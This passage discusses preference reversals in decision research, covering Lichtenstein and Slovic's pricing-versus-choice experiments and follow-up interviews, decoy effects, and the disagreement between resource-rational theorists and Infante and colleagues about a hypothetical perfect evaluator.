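A similar argument may apply to prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that pricing a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward might save effort and usually give acceptable results, as long as nobody tries to exploit it. In their example, the two bets differed in average pay-off by only one cent, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

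This account does not establish how far the observer's explanation is correct. The plain pen may provide information about the nice pen or make owning it more satisfying, and a person could make the same choices in either case. For the mug, the observer would also need to know whether owners overestimate its value or choosers underestimate it.

The resource-rational theorists and Infante and colleagues disagree about how people would choose if they could evaluate their options perfectly. If SuperReasoner had stable values and didn't need to estimate them, he would ignore both the decoy and the display. If his values are incomplete, the decoy and the display might still influence his choice.

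Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews provide a little evidence. In their third experiment, 14 people played for real money, and the researchers then urged 11 of those who had shown reversals to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after learning how they could lose points in a cycle, and two refused. The nine who changed may have discovered what they really preferred, or made up a consistent answer because the interviewer kept pressing them. A better test would be to ask some people to reconsider their prices and others to reconsider their choices, then check whether both groups arrived at the same ranking.
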